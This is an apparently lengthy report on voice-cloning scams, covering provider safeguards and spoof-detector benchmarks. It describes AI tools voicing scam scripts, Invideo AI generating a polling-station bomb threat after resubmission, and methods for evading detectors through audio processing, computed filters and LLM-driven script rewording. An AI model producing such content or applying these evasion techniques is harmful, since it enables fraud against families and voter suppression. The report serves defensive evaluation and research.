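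These lists don't protect private people. ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* limits the safeguard to "prominent public figures", which excludes Del Mastro's daughter. A provider could let anybody add their voice, but with a million people on the list, it would need a false match rate of around one in 100 million per comparison to keep wrongful refusals at 1%. It would also have to store a million voiceprints, and the daughter would have had to register with every provider before the scammers chose her. Lists are better suited to stopping fake celebrity endorsements, which turn up in investment fraud, the source of most AI-related losses in the FBI's figures. Even then, a fraudster can pick a celebrity who isn't on the list or use a provider that has no list.

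### Screening the text

In text-to-speech, the provider sees every word before the clone speaks it. The simplest filter looks for phrases on a list. A more capable one uses a language model or another classifier to judge the purpose of the whole script, so changing a few words makes less difference. The provider can refuse a suspicious script, or produce the audio and send the script to a human reviewer. For voice conversion, the provider has to transcribe the customer's recording first.

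According to ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections*, published for the 2026 elections, the company's automated systems look for scams and fraud among other violations, can block some content before it is generated, and may classify finished audio for human review. In January 2024, chief executive Mati Staniszewski said five of the company's 40 staff worked on moderation. The company had generated more than 100 years of audio in twelve months, and five people listening full-time for a year could have checked roughly 1% of it. The company has grown a great deal since then, and its audio output presumably has too, so moderation still depends almost entirely on what the software flags.

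The Consumer Federation of America's testers gave Speechify scripts that included four well-known scams: a demand for a small fee to release a parcel, a boss's urgent request for gift cards, a tax official's threat of criminal charges, and an arrested grandchild's plea for bail money. Speechify voiced all four, in cloned and ready-made voices, without a warning or refusal. Studio delivered scam scripts in what the complaint calls a "breathless, panicked voice".

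The complaint concludes from these results, and from company policies under which staff do not monitor or systematically review what users make, that Speechify may have no content moderation at all. The tests can't quite establish that, because a customer would not see a flag that went only to a reviewer. But a review the next day would be too late to protect the grandmother targeted by the bail script. The scripts were also about the easiest for a scam filter to catch, since the testers copied known scams without disguising them.

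Even where a filter exists, it can be unreliable. During the 2024 tests, Invideo AI, a video-making service, refused to produce a bomb threat against polling stations because it "promotes fear and potential misinformation". It refused for only two of the eight politicians, and complied when the researchers submitted the identical request again. In another run, it expanded a short prompt about bomb threats into a minute-long speech in Biden's voice that urged people to stay away from the polls. The Center for Countering Digital Hate attributes this to a default setting that lets the software write its own text.

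An attacker who expects a filter can reword the script, though a good classifier might catch many rewordings. Detection is much harder when the clone doesn't need to say anything suspicious. Del Mastro heard her daughter's voice panic and apologise, while the man on the line made all the demands. If the scammers typed that apology into a cloning service, the text included no threat or mention of a ransom or bank transfer. A filter strict enough to refuse it would also refuse many scenes in audiobooks and films.

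Filters also have trouble with honest uses of suspicious text. A bank may want to play its customers an example of the gift-card scam to warn them about it. ElevenLabs admits on its policy page, *Safety*, that its safeguards sometimes block good customers and miss malicious ones. Providers could reduce both errors by judging the script together with the account. A tearful apology from a production company with a three-year history is probably fiction, while the same words from an hour-old account, in a voice cloned from a short clip, would justify a delay and a closer look. An attacker could respond by keeping accounts open for months before using them, but that takes time and money, and a ban would then be a bigger loss.

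### Tracing the Biden robocall

A provider that logs which account generated each piece of audio can, in principle, trace a harmful clip back to the customer. ElevenLabs says its systems can do this. However, the investigator needs to have the clip and know which company's logs to search.

The robocall of January 2024 is the best-documented example. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote a message in which Biden appeared to tell New Hampshire Democrats to save their votes for November. On Saturday 20 January he emailed it to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician, who generated the speech with ElevenLabs and returned two versions about an hour and a quarter later, for which he earned $150. According to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, a calling company had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 on Sunday evening, two days before the primary.

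ElevenLabs already offered a public tool for recognising its own speech. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) report in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account* that Bloomberg ran a recording of the call through the tool and got a 2% likelihood that the audio was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. The phone line had degraded the sound. Pindrop, a company that sells voice-fraud detection, removed the noise and silence, cut the recording into 155 quarter-second pieces, and compared them with speech from more than 100 text-to-speech systems. It concluded that the audio almost certainly came from ElevenLabs. When Bloomberg ran the cleaned version through ElevenLabs' tool, the likelihood rose to 84%.

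ElevenLabs learned of Pindrop's finding that week, traced the clip to its creator and suspended the account, according to a person familiar with the matter. The company could use its logs to trace the clip, but only after an outside laboratory had shown where to look and the calls had gone out. Customers had to pay for cloning by credit card, but Murphy and colleagues could not establish whether the company gave the card details to the New Hampshire authorities.

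Investigators found Kramer by tracing the calls instead. An industry group that traces illegal calls identified Lingo Telecom as the company that put some of Kramer's calls on the network. Lingo's records led investigators to a second firm and then to the calling company, whose client was Kramer. The FCC cites Pindrop's analysis and an NBC News report for the link to ElevenLabs. The provider's log would have pointed to the magician, who made the audio but sent it only to Kramer.

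The regulator fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges, after his lawyers argued that the state's voter suppression law did not cover the primary and that the message never named Biden. Ramer (2025) reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that Kramer did not intend to pay the fine. Kramer has since refused to pay three voters the $22,500 that a federal court awarded them in November 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

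This case was unusually easy to trace. Thousands of people received the same message, reporters had a recording the next day, and those responsible lived in the United States and had left emails and payment records. Victims of a family-emergency call often have no recording, so investigators may have nothing to match against a provider's logs. A provider could search stored scripts for words the victim remembers, but it would have to keep everyone's scripts long enough, and investigators would still have to guess which provider to ask. Even a successful search might lead only to a false name and a stolen card. The threat of tracing probably deters a consultant with a business to protect more than it deters a gang abroad.

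### What Senator Hassan asked

Full answers to Senator Hassan's letters to ElevenLabs and three other providers would fill many of these gaps. She asked each company how many users it had banned for scams, how it keeps them from returning, and when it reports them to the police. She also asked how often it tests and updates any list of scam phrases, and whether it detects customers who pose as bank or government officials.

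Her most useful questions are about rates. In the letters published by the Joint Economic Committee, she asks each company how many attempts at cloning without consent it detected, and how many of those it caught before the clone existed and how many only afterwards. She also asks what percentage of attempts to clone public figures the company stops in real time, which for ElevenLabs means the success rate of No-Go Voices.

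ElevenLabs told the press it has "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including blocks on public figures and automated and human review. The other three companies did not immediately reply to requests for comment, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*. None of the four appears to have published an answer to the senator. ElevenLabs' descriptions of its sign-up checks, blocked voices and text screening, including its description for the 2026 elections, give no success rates.

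Even a complete answer would need careful reading, because a company can count only the attempts it knows about. If a provider stops 90 attempts to clone listed voices and later discovers ten that got through, it can truthfully report a success rate of 90%. But if another 100 clones went unnoticed, the true rate is 45%. A provider with poor monitoring would therefore tend to report better figures than one that searches thoroughly for failures. Outside testers avoid this problem by submitting a known number of samples, which is how the Center for Countering Digital Hate could count ElevenLabs' misses as well as its blocks.

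## How spoof detectors work and how they perform on unfamiliar audio

A provider needs a spoof detector to tell whether a consent statement is synthetic, and a phone company needs one to recognize a voice that a caller cloned on their own computer. Several vendors' detectors now have error rates below 1% on a standard test. In academic tests from the same year, other detectors, tested on different recordings, had error rates close to the 50% expected from guessing. Which error rate would apply to a call like the one to Deborah Del Mastro depends on what the detector responds to.

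### From a recording to a verdict

Most recent detectors share a basic design. *BreathNet* (Ye, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes one example. The detector takes about four seconds of audio, cutting longer clips and repeating shorter ones. It passes the waveform to XLS-R, a speech model with 300 million parameters, already trained on a huge amount of unlabelled speech in many languages. XLS-R divides the four seconds into 201 slices and describes each slice with 1,024 numbers. These numbers capture the sounds, the voice, and traces of the microphone, the room and any compression. Ye and colleagues train XLS-R further so that it keeps the information that helps to separate real speech from fake.

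They also add a module for breathing, because synthesisers often render breaths badly. During training, separate software marks the slices that contain a breath, and the module amplifies them. A parallel branch measures the energy in different frequency bands, where vocoders and compression leave traces. The breathing module seems to help, since removing it raised the EER from 4.70% to 6.16% on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake internet clips of celebrities and politicians.

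A classifier then reduces these numbers to a verdict. BreathNet uses a network that processes the slices forwards and backwards. The best-known alternative is AASIST, which treats stretches of time and bands of frequency as points in a graph and learns which points and connections matter for the verdict. AASIST can work directly from the waveform or on top of a pre-trained model such as XLS-R. Researchers call the combination with XLS-R "XLSR+AASIST".

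The detector outputs a score, which the operator compares with a threshold. The score often lies between 0 and 1, but it usually isn't a reliable probability that the clip is fake. A clip that scores 0.9 doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of being fake, because that chance also depends on how common fakes are and how closely the clip resembles the training data.

### Accidents of the training data

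During training, software adjusts the detector to reduce its errors on labelled examples. The Amphion Team's *Teffic-Audio* (2026), which describes another detector of this type, gives the usual formula for the error:

L = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Here *N* is the number of clips, *yᵢ* is 1 if clip *i* is fake and 0 if it is genuine, and *pᵢ* is the detector's score for that clip. The error falls whenever fakes score higher and genuine clips score lower. Nothing in the formula is specific to voices or synthesis, so the detector can reduce its error by using any difference between the fake and genuine recordings.

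Suppose the genuine clips in a training set begin with half a second of silence, because the speakers paused before reading, while the synthetic clips begin at once. A detector could reach near-zero error on those clips, and on test clips from the same source, by measuring the opening silence and ignoring the speech. It would then fail on a genuine phone message that starts mid-word, or on a clone that starts with a pause. Researchers do guard against this. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) lengthened short clips in *ML-ITW* by repeating the speech, because adding silence could have biased the results.

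Developers can easily spot and remove accidental differences in silence between real and fake clips. But a detector can rely just as well on differences in microphones, loudness or file compression, or on a watermark that one provider adds to all its speech. Each clip contains more than 200,000 numbers, so a developer can't easily tell which differences the detector has picked up.

Error rates above 50% strongly suggest that this has happened, because a detector that does much worse than guessing must be using a cue that points the wrong way in the new data. Li and colleagues tested a detector called ML_SSLFG that had an EER of 0.45% on the standard 2019 test. On French clips from social media its EER was 80.42%, which means it mostly rated genuine speakers as more synthetic than the fakes. The French sample is small, so the exact figure is uncertain, but chance alone rarely produces an EER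 that far above 50%.

### ASVspoof 2019 and the tests that followed

That standard test comes from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges for spoof detectors that began in 2015. The 2019 edition contains fakes from 19 synthesis systems. Developers train on examples from six of them, and the other 13 appear only in the test. The test therefore includes unfamiliar generators, but its recordings otherwise come from the same source as the training recordings.

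*Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni et al., 2025) is a public leaderboard that runs each detector on 14 test sets. Its first comparison included 12 open detectors, 11 of them trained on ASVspoof 2019, and three commercial ones. The table shows the EERs of five systems on four of the sets. ASVspoof 5 is the 2024 edition of the challenge, and CodecFake contains speech passed through neural codecs, which are networks that compress audio and rebuild it.

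| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | ASVspoof 5 | CodecFake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST (open) | 0.82% | 43.00% | 35.53% | 51.05% |
| XLSR+SLS (open) | 0.23% | 7.45% | 18.76% | 33.43% |
| XLSR-Mamba (open) | 0.42% | 6.70% | 14.40% | 35.26% |
| Resemble AI (commercial) | 1.32% | 3.94% | 16.29% | 33.04% |
| Whispeak (commercial) | 0.39% | 1.26% | 9.92% | 0.86% |

The scores in the first column give a buyer little reason to prefer one detector over another. The two open systems built on XLS-R perform far better on internet recordings than AASIST alone, so pre-training helps a great deal. But roughly a third of their classifications on CodecFake were still wrong. Adding simulated room echo to ASVspoof 5 raised EER by about half for the three open detectors that the team tested.

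Even these figures understate the errors to expect in a real deployment. An EER uses the threshold at which the two error rates are equal on that particular test set, but an operator has to choose a threshold before knowing what calls will come in. Dowerah and colleagues therefore also calculated a pooled EER, with one threshold for all 14 sets. For XLSR-Mamba it was 20.12%, compared with an average of 14.21% when each set had its own threshold. The problem was starker in Li and colleagues' tests, where XLSR+AASIST had an EER of 7.25% on In-the-Wild but labelled only 56% of the clips correctly, presumably because its threshold suited the training data and not the new recordings.

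*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages that social media users, or visitors to the detection site TrueMedia.org, had flagged as possibly fake in 2024. It measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine clip, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The open audio models had scored close to 1 on their original tests, but on this audio their AUROC fell by 48% on average, which left them close to chance. No open model for audio, video or images scored above 0.58. Chandra and colleagues suspect that the models had learned correlations found only in academic data.

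Commercial detectors did better. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues report that the best of eight reached an accuracy of 0.89 and an AUROC of 0.93. They work for Neural Defend, which sells a competing detector. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) also reports that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. Chandra and colleagues think 90% should be achievable, since their own labellers disagreed on only 7.9% of the audio clips they checked.

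The labelling method may have slightly inflated the commercial products' scores. When the team couldn't establish from outside sources whether a clip was fake, they labelled it fake only if they could hear signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. A fake that fooled nearly all such products would therefore have tended to be left out of the test.

### Commercial detectors on ASVspoof 5

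The ASVspoof 5 test set has 680,774 clips. Its fakes come from 16 attack methods absent from the training data, some of them designed to mislead detectors. The clips appear in 12 conditions, ranging from uncompressed audio to phone codecs and Bluetooth. Selvarajan and colleagues report an equal error rate (EER) of 29.12% for the organisers' baseline, AASIST, and 2.59% for the best entry in the open condition, which let teams use outside training data. Academic results since then fall between these figures, including BreathNet's 4.94%, which it reached using only the official training data.

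Commercial detectors have since reached much lower EERs on this set. When Dowerah and colleagues published their comparison in September 2025, the three commercial systems had EERs between 9.92% and 16.29%. Selvarajan and colleagues report that by November 2026 the same leaderboard showed 0.38% for Modulate, 0.45% for Resemble AI, 0.71% for Whispeak and 0.79% for Hiya. Neural Defend reports 0.14% for its own detector, ARCAS 290M.

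Resemble AI's fall from 16.29% to 0.45% in little more than a year is too large to dismiss, but it is unclear how much of it would carry over to other recordings. The test clips and their labels have been public for some time, so developers can study where their systems fail and collect similar data. Neural Defend states that it did no fine-tuning for any benchmark, but its original training data could still have contained similar material. The leaderboard also doesn't show whether it uses all 680,774 clips.

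Podonos, which runs another leaderboard, keeps its labels private, so vendors can't tune their systems to the answers. Neural Defend's ARCAS ranked first of 28 systems, with 99.93% accuracy. But according to the company's own report, *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), Podonos built the test from VCTK, LJ Speech and LibriTTS. Many developers know these collections well, and they contain clear recordings of people reading aloud, which sound very different from a frightened caller on a bad line.

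Even a recent system can do well on one collection of recordings and poorly on another. Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles*, trained a version of XLSR+AASIST on SpoofCeleb, a large set of celebrity voices, and measured an EER of 0.16% on other SpoofCeleb clips. They then combined it with speaker verification for a challenge that scored both tasks together, where lower scores are better. Their system scored 0.05 on SpoofCeleb and 0.41 on ASVspoof 5. Two competing teams scored 0.04 and 0.03 on the same ASVspoof 5 recordings, so low scores were possible and the weakness lay in this system and its training.

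### Clips from social media and unfamiliar devices

ML-ITW is the social-media set on which ML_SSLFG did so badly in French. Li and colleagues built it from seven platforms, and it has 24,529 clips of 180 public figures in 14 languages. All eleven academic detectors they tested on it had EERs between 40.49% and 50.03%. XLSR+AASIST had an EER of 0.15% on ASVspoof 2019 and 7.25% on In-the-Wild, but 49.40% on ML-ITW.

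In Neural Defend's own test, ARCAS had an EER of 11.05% on the same clips. At its normal threshold, it caught 79% of the fakes and flagged 4.3% of the genuine clips. Of the fakes it missed, 72% scored below 0.1 on its scale from 0 to 1, so lowering the threshold a little would not have caught them. Results varied widely between groups. ARCAS flagged 12.8% of the genuine clips from the Chinese video site Bilibili and caught only 22.7% of the Russian fakes, though there were just 44 of those.

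Some of these errors may come from wrong labels. Li and colleagues counted a clip as fake if its poster said so, or if the words clearly clashed with the public figure's known views. They checked the second kind against reliable sources and discarded doubtful cases, but a clip of a good human impersonator could still have been counted as fake. Such mislabeling could account for a few percentage points of error, but not for a detector's error rate rising from 0.15% to 49%.

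*AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that gives a better idea of what a determined team can do against unfamiliar speech. All entrants trained their detectors on the same clips from 20 generators. The test used 27 other sources of fakes, including replayed clips, together with genuine recordings from phones, cars and smart glasses. The competition ranked systems by Macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for genuine clips and one for fakes. Each F1 score combines precision, the share of the detector's verdicts for that class that are right, with recall, the share of clips in that class that it finds. A perfect Macro-F1 is 100%.

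The organisers' strongest baseline, another version of XLSR+AASIST, scored 99.70% on development clips from the familiar generators and 76.73% on the test. The winning team reached 90.71%. It combined three detectors built on a newer pre-trained model and made the training clips much more varied by simulating noise, echo, compression and replay. It also balanced the training examples across generators and set its threshold using held-out data.

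The five best systems caught an average of only 73% of fakes made with BigVGAN, a vocoder, but nearly all the fakes from most other generators. BigVGAN also accounted for 635 of the 665 fakes that Neural Defend's detector missed on SpeechFake, another large test set. An average over dozens of generators hides this weakness, which someone choosing a detector would want to know about.

The detectors had at least as much trouble with genuine recordings. On one source, 3D-Speaker, the five systems accepted between 17% and 80% of the genuine clips and labelled the rest fake. People may be better at recognising genuine speech. Sun and colleagues cite a comparison in which human listeners did so more reliably than several detectors and also noticed some robotic-sounding fakes that the detectors missed.

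### Emotional, edited and replayed speech

Most test sets contain calm reading, unlike the crying and panic Del Mastro heard. For *AffectDF*, Mahapatra, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated about 260 hours of speech with 21 attack methods in neutral, happy, angry, sad and surprised voices. AASIST, trained on ASVspoof 2019, had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.83% on that dataset's own test set, 35.53% on ASVspoof 5 and 56.40% on AffectDF. XLSR-Mamba's EERs on the same three tests were 0.20%, 15.54% and 29.78%.

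The newer synthesis methods in AffectDF probably explain more of the detectors' failure to generalise than emotion does, although Mahapatra and colleagues attribute the failure to emotion. In their results, AASIST's EER was 65.45% for neutral voices and 41.82% for sad ones, and XLSR-Mamba also did worse on neutral speech than on sad speech. If emotion were the main problem, neutral speech should have been the easiest.

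Training on emotional speech didn't reliably help either. ProSDD, the best detector on AffectDF after training on ASVspoof 5, had an EER of 12.49%. The same design trained on AffectDF's own training data had an EER of 48.14%, but that data came from only four speakers, so a detector could easily learn features unrelated to spoofing. None of the emotions in AffectDF quite matches the terror of a staged kidnapping, so the test provides little evidence of how a detector would perform on such speech.

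Detectors can also miss recordings that are only partly fake. PartialEdit consists of genuine sentences in which software has replaced a single word. The detector ARCAS caught 31% of the sentences edited with one program and 37% of those edited with another. When the whole file had also passed through the editing program's neural codec, ARCAS caught every edited sentence. The codec had not made the edited word any more suspicious, so ARCAS must have been responding to traces that the codec left throughout the file.

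On LlamaPartialSpoof, a similar dataset with longer inserted phrases, ARCAS caught 99.97% of fully fake clips but 4% of clips that were less than a tenth fake. A detector that gave one verdict for a whole call would face a situation similar to the second group in a call like Del Mastro's, where the daughter's voice lasted only seconds.

Replaying a clip through a loudspeaker and recording it again weakens the evidence of cloning throughout the clip. EchoFake contains speech from eleven recent cloning systems, both as original files and as replayed recordings. ARCAS caught 99.84% of the original fakes but only 57.62% of the replayed ones, and it passed more than 99% of genuine speech in both conditions. Detectors trained on EchoFake made the opposite error, accepting only about two thirds of the replayed genuine speech. They seem to have learned partly to recognise replay itself. Callers who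 play a finished clip aloud, as Del Mastro's may have done, also send it through a loudspeaker and a microphone, even if they don't mean to fool any software.

All the figures for ARCAS come from Neural Defend, which deserves some credit for publishing the bad ones. The table compares the figures.

| Test of ARCAS 290M by Neural Defend | Fakes caught | Genuine clips flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 99.94% | 0.16% |
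| EchoFake, original files | 99.84% | 0.06% |
| EchoFake, replayed | 57.62% | 0.63% |
| ML-ITW, social media | 78.84% | 4.26% |
| LlamaPartialSpoof, under a tenth fake | 4.00% | None of 10,573 |
| PartialEdit, one word changed | 66.91% | No genuine speech in the set |

The PartialEdit figure looks much better than 31% or 37% because it averages results for files that went through the codec with results for files that didn't.

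### What separates the good results from the bad

The comparison between commercial and academic detectors is unfair because many of the academic detectors in these tests are older published models trained on one small collection from 2019, with 2,580 genuine clips, while a vendor can keep adding new generators and recordings to its training data. The results therefore don't establish that companies have solved a problem that universities haven't.

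*Teffic-Audio* presents a detector of ordinary design trained on open data. The Amphion Team put most of its effort into the training, combining 14 collections of fakes with five more of genuine speech. The team drew equal numbers of clips from each generator, so that the largest collections wouldn't dominate, and altered half the clips with noise, echo, phone codecs or lost packets. In July 2026 the detector had a pooled EER of 1.454% on the 14 test sets of the Speech DF Arena, the lowest of any public system there, including commercial ones. A smaller version, with four of the original 24 processing blocks, reached 3.346%. However, some of the training collections are the official training parts of the same benchmarks, so much of the test audio was less unfamiliar than it would be for a detector trained without them.

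Li and colleagues isolated the effect of training data by training the same detector, XLSR+AASIST, separately on eight collections. Its EER on ML-ITW was 49.40% after training on ASVspoof 2019 and 27.65% after training on SpoofCeleb, whose speech comes from less controlled recordings. This is a big improvement, but the detector still misclassified more than a quarter of the audio, so a broader collection isn't enough by itself.

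The partial and replayed clips suggest that detection is also limited by how much evidence of cloning a recording contains. ARCAS detects speech from the cloning systems in EchoFake almost perfectly, but it is less reliable when that speech is played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded, which removes much of what it relies on. Training on more generators can't restore the lost traces, though training on more replayed speech might teach a detector to use those that survive.

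The excellent results on clean, fully synthetic files are therefore the wrong ones to rely on for a family-emergency call, which may combine a short clip, a loudspeaker, a phone codec and a distressed voice. None of these tests covers that combination. Phone compression alone looks manageable, since ARCAS had EERs below 0.4% in every transmission condition of ASVspoof 5. The other difficulties seem likely to matter more.

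### Alarms in a million calls

Clones are so rare among phone calls that even a detector with a tenth of the 5% error rates in the earlier example would raise mostly false alarms. If 100 calls in a million contain a clone, a detector that makes 0.5% errors of each kind would catch 99 or 100 of them. It would also flag 0.5% of the 999,900 genuine calls, which is about 5,000. The share of alarms that are right is

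99.5 / (99.5 + 4,999.5) ≈ 2%.

The first row below repeats this example. The others apply error rates that Neural Defend measured for ARCAS to the same million calls.

| Error rates | Clones caught | Genuine calls flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of each kind | 99 or 100 | About 5,000 | 2% |
| ARCAS on ASVspoof 5 | 100 | About 1,600 | 6% |
| ARCAS on ML-ITW | 79 | About 42,600 | 0.2% |

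For half its alarms to be right, the detector could flag only about one genuine call in 10,000. A rate that low is hard even to verify. ARCAS raised no false alarms on the 10,573 genuine clips in LlamaPartialSpoof, but this doesn't prove that it meets the standard. Zero errors in a sample of that size are statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%, or nearly 300 wrongly flagged calls in the million. The clips also came from audiobooks, so the rate on phone calls could differ.

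Checking a call in short pieces would help to catch a brief clone in a long conversation, but it makes false alarms more common. A five-minute call contains 75 four-second pieces. If each genuine piece had an independent 0.5% chance of triggering an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.995⁷⁵, or 31%. Errors tend to cluster on particular voices and phone lines, so the real figure would be lower, but some people would trigger the alarm on nearly every call. Neural Defend found that its detector flagged 22% of genuine Polish speech in one test set, but less than 5% in each of the other seven languages.

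A detector's alarms are much more reliable where fakes are common. If one in ten of the clips that people send to a fact-checking service is fake, about 96% of the alarms from the detector with a 0.5% error rate are correct. A provider checking consent statements may be in a similar position if many of those who fail the other tests are fraudsters.

On ordinary calls, a detector's usefulness depends largely on what happens when it flags a call. Blocking every flagged call would cut off 5,000 genuine callers per million calls to stop 100 clones. If a bank instead asked each flagged caller a ten-second question, the false alarms would take up about 14 hours of staff time per million calls. Showing a warning on the customer's own phone also takes few resources, but someone who receives five calls a day would see a false warning about every 40 days, and would probably have learned to ignore them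 by the time a scammer called using a relative's cloned voice.

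## Spoof detectors against attackers who adapt

Several vendors' detectors have error rates below 1% on ASVspoof 5, but fraudsters can make new recordings and keep altering them until a detector accepts one. They can run the finished audio through ordinary processing, add a distortion computed to fool a detector, look for words and voices that a detector handles badly, or retrain the speech generator. Ordinary processing takes only an audio editor. Retraining a generator takes machine-learning skill, but a fraudster can do it once and use the result on every call.

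### Ordinary processing

In *DeePen*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) tested whether everyday changes to a recording, such as noise, echo and compression, can fool a detector that the attacker has never tried. They took 200 genuine and 200 fake clips from each of two collections and applied 17 kinds of change, one at a time. They then ran the altered clips through six academic detectors and three commercial ones from unnamed vendors. The table shows the commercial results on the newer collection, which has speech from more than 55 synthesis systems.

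| Detector | Fakes caught, unprocessed | Fakes caught after the most damaging change | Genuine clips accepted, unprocessed | Genuine clips accepted after the most damaging change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System I | 94% | 13% | 100% | 35% |
| System II | 99% | 81% | 100% | 6% |
| System III | 100% | 48% | 82% | 1% |

The same kind of change hid fakes best from all three systems on both collections, so an attacker who discovered it on one system could have used it on the other two. System I still caught at least 59% of the fakes after any of the other 16 changes. Several changes made both genuine and fake clips look more synthetic, which doesn't help a fraudster but gets honest callers flagged.

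Newer academic detectors have similar weaknesses. *From Scores to Evidence* (2026) tested three detectors built on pre-trained speech models. Their average EERs were 12.8% to 14.8% across 24 variants of ordinary audio processing, but 31% to 71% on each detector's worst variant. For two of the detectors, the worst variant was noise as loud as the speech, which would also make a call hard for the victim to follow.

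### Proteus and its eight clips

Resemble AI runs automated attacks on its own spoof detector and discards the clips that the processing has spoiled. *Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) describes the software, also called Proteus, and the results of one run, published in June 2026. The software applies ordinary changes to a clip in chains of two or three steps, sends the result to the detector, and receives a score from 0 (genuine) to 1 (fake), so it has black-box access with scores. Its library has 35 kinds of change in about 110 variants, which allows some 1.3 million three-step chains per clip, so the software extends only the short chains that moved the score most.

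The run used eight source clips, four genuine and four fake, and produced 17,405 candidate chains. Before querying the detector, the software checked that a speech recogniser still got nearly the same words and that a speaker embedding still matched the original voice. It rejected 12,558 chains, or 72%, and kept 4,847. Some of the chains it kept moved the detector's score almost as far as it can go, including a two-step chain that raised a genuine clip's score by 0.99. The order of the steps also mattered, since a step with little effect on its own could make the next one much more effective.

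The 100 largest score shifts were all on genuine speech. Müller and colleagues conclude that their detector is much easier to push into a false positive than a false negative, and they suspect that it mistakes the by-products of processing for the glitches of older synthesisers.

One clip is enough to prove that this detector can label an intelligible, recognisable recording of a real person "fake", but eight clips are too few to show how often that happens. The 4,847 chains are much closer to eight observations than to 4,847, because all the chains applied to one clip share its voice, microphone and starting score. The paper doesn't break down the top 100 by clip. If they all came from a single clip, there was a 50% chance that it would be a genuine one anyway. If all four genuine clips contributed, they outranked all four fakes, which would happen by chance one time in 70. The *DeePen*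 results point in the same direction, so the asymmetry is probably real for this kind of processing.

The finding is less reassuring about fakes than it looks. Proteus ranks chains by the size of the shift, but a fake only needs to fall below the detector's threshold, and a shift too small for the top 100 could be enough. The paper doesn't report how many of the four fakes fell below the threshold. Even if none did, a sample of four couldn't statistically rule out that about half of all fakes are vulnerable.

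For a bank or phone company, the immediate problem is honest callers being flagged as fake because of bad lines. Someone could also process a genuine recording to discredit it. In *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026), adding a watermark to genuine speech pushed a commercial detector's results towards "fake".

### Distortions computed against a detector

Attackers with white-box access can calculate how to alter a fake to fool the detector, rather than using trial and error as Proteus does. *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (Alavi, 2026) tested an attack that learns one short filter, a fixed change to the balance of frequencies, and applies it to every fake. The attack raised the EER of XLSR+AASIST from 0.5% to 14.0% on ASVspoof 2019 and from 11.0% to 37.2% on In-the-Wild. The filter could alter the sound without limit, so some of the successful fakes may no longer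 have resembled the target speaker.

The filters transferred only partly to other versions of the detector. When Alavi tested filters computed against the standard detector on 12 versions with different training, the versions' EERs on ASVspoof 2019 rose from 0.9% to 2.9% without an attack to between 3.4% and 8.7% with one. These versions shared a design and a training collection with the original, which should have made transfer easier.

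An attacker without the detector's files can train a substitute that imitates it and compute the distortion against the substitute. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this type that succeeded more than 90% of the time against AASIST and another academic detector, RawNet2. Its success depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target. The survey also finds that computed distortions often fail when the audio is played through a loudspeaker, so they are less suited to a phone scam than to a file upload.

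### Choosing the words and the voice

A detector can score the same cloned voice differently depending on the words spoken. In *What You Read Isn't What You Hear*, Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2025) used software that replaced words with near-synonyms, generated the speech again, and kept the replacements that moved the detector's score toward genuine. The software added no distortion to the audio. It needed to see the detector's scores but not its internal workings.

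They tried this on two unnamed commercial detectors, with 100 scripts for each speech system. The first detector's accuracy fell from 95% to 32% on speech from OpenAI's system, but only from 100% to 98% on clones made with Coqui, an open system. The second detector's accuracy never fell below 96%, but it also labelled a lot of genuine speech as fake, which makes a detector harder to evade.

In a simulated scam, based on one in which fraudsters posed as the actor Brad Pitt, the first detector rated every line from the cloned voice as less than 1% likely to be genuine. After the lines were reworded, it rated them 58% to 90% likely to be genuine. Nobody tested whether the new lines would still convince a victim, and some of the substitutions read oddly. A scammer staging a kidnapping would also have hardly any words to replace, since the cloned voice would only cry and apologise briefly.

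*FoeGlass* (Dehdashtian, Seidman and colleagues, June 2026) gives the attacker more freedom. A language model writes new scripts and, where the speech system allows it, chooses settings such as voice and speed. After each attempt, the model receives the detector's score and a warning if the new clip is too similar to earlier ones. It needs no access to the internals of the detector or the speech system.

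The main experiment covered eight academic detectors and three open speech systems, with 500 clips per combination, repeated five times. An appendix adds five more, including two recent large detectors, DF_Arena_500M and DF_Arena_1B. The table shows a selection. The ViT and AST detectors use designs from image recognition and audio classification, respectively, and the names in brackets are their training datasets.

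| Detector | Speech system | FoeGlass clips that evaded it | Ordinary scripts that evaded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (VoxCelebSpoof) | xTTS-v2 | 96.3% | 2.2% |
| AST (ASVspoof 5) | xTTS-v2 | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| AASIST | VITS | 31.6% | 4.5% |
| DF_Arena_500M | Kokoro | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| DF_Arena_1B | Kokoro | 27.2% | 0.6% |

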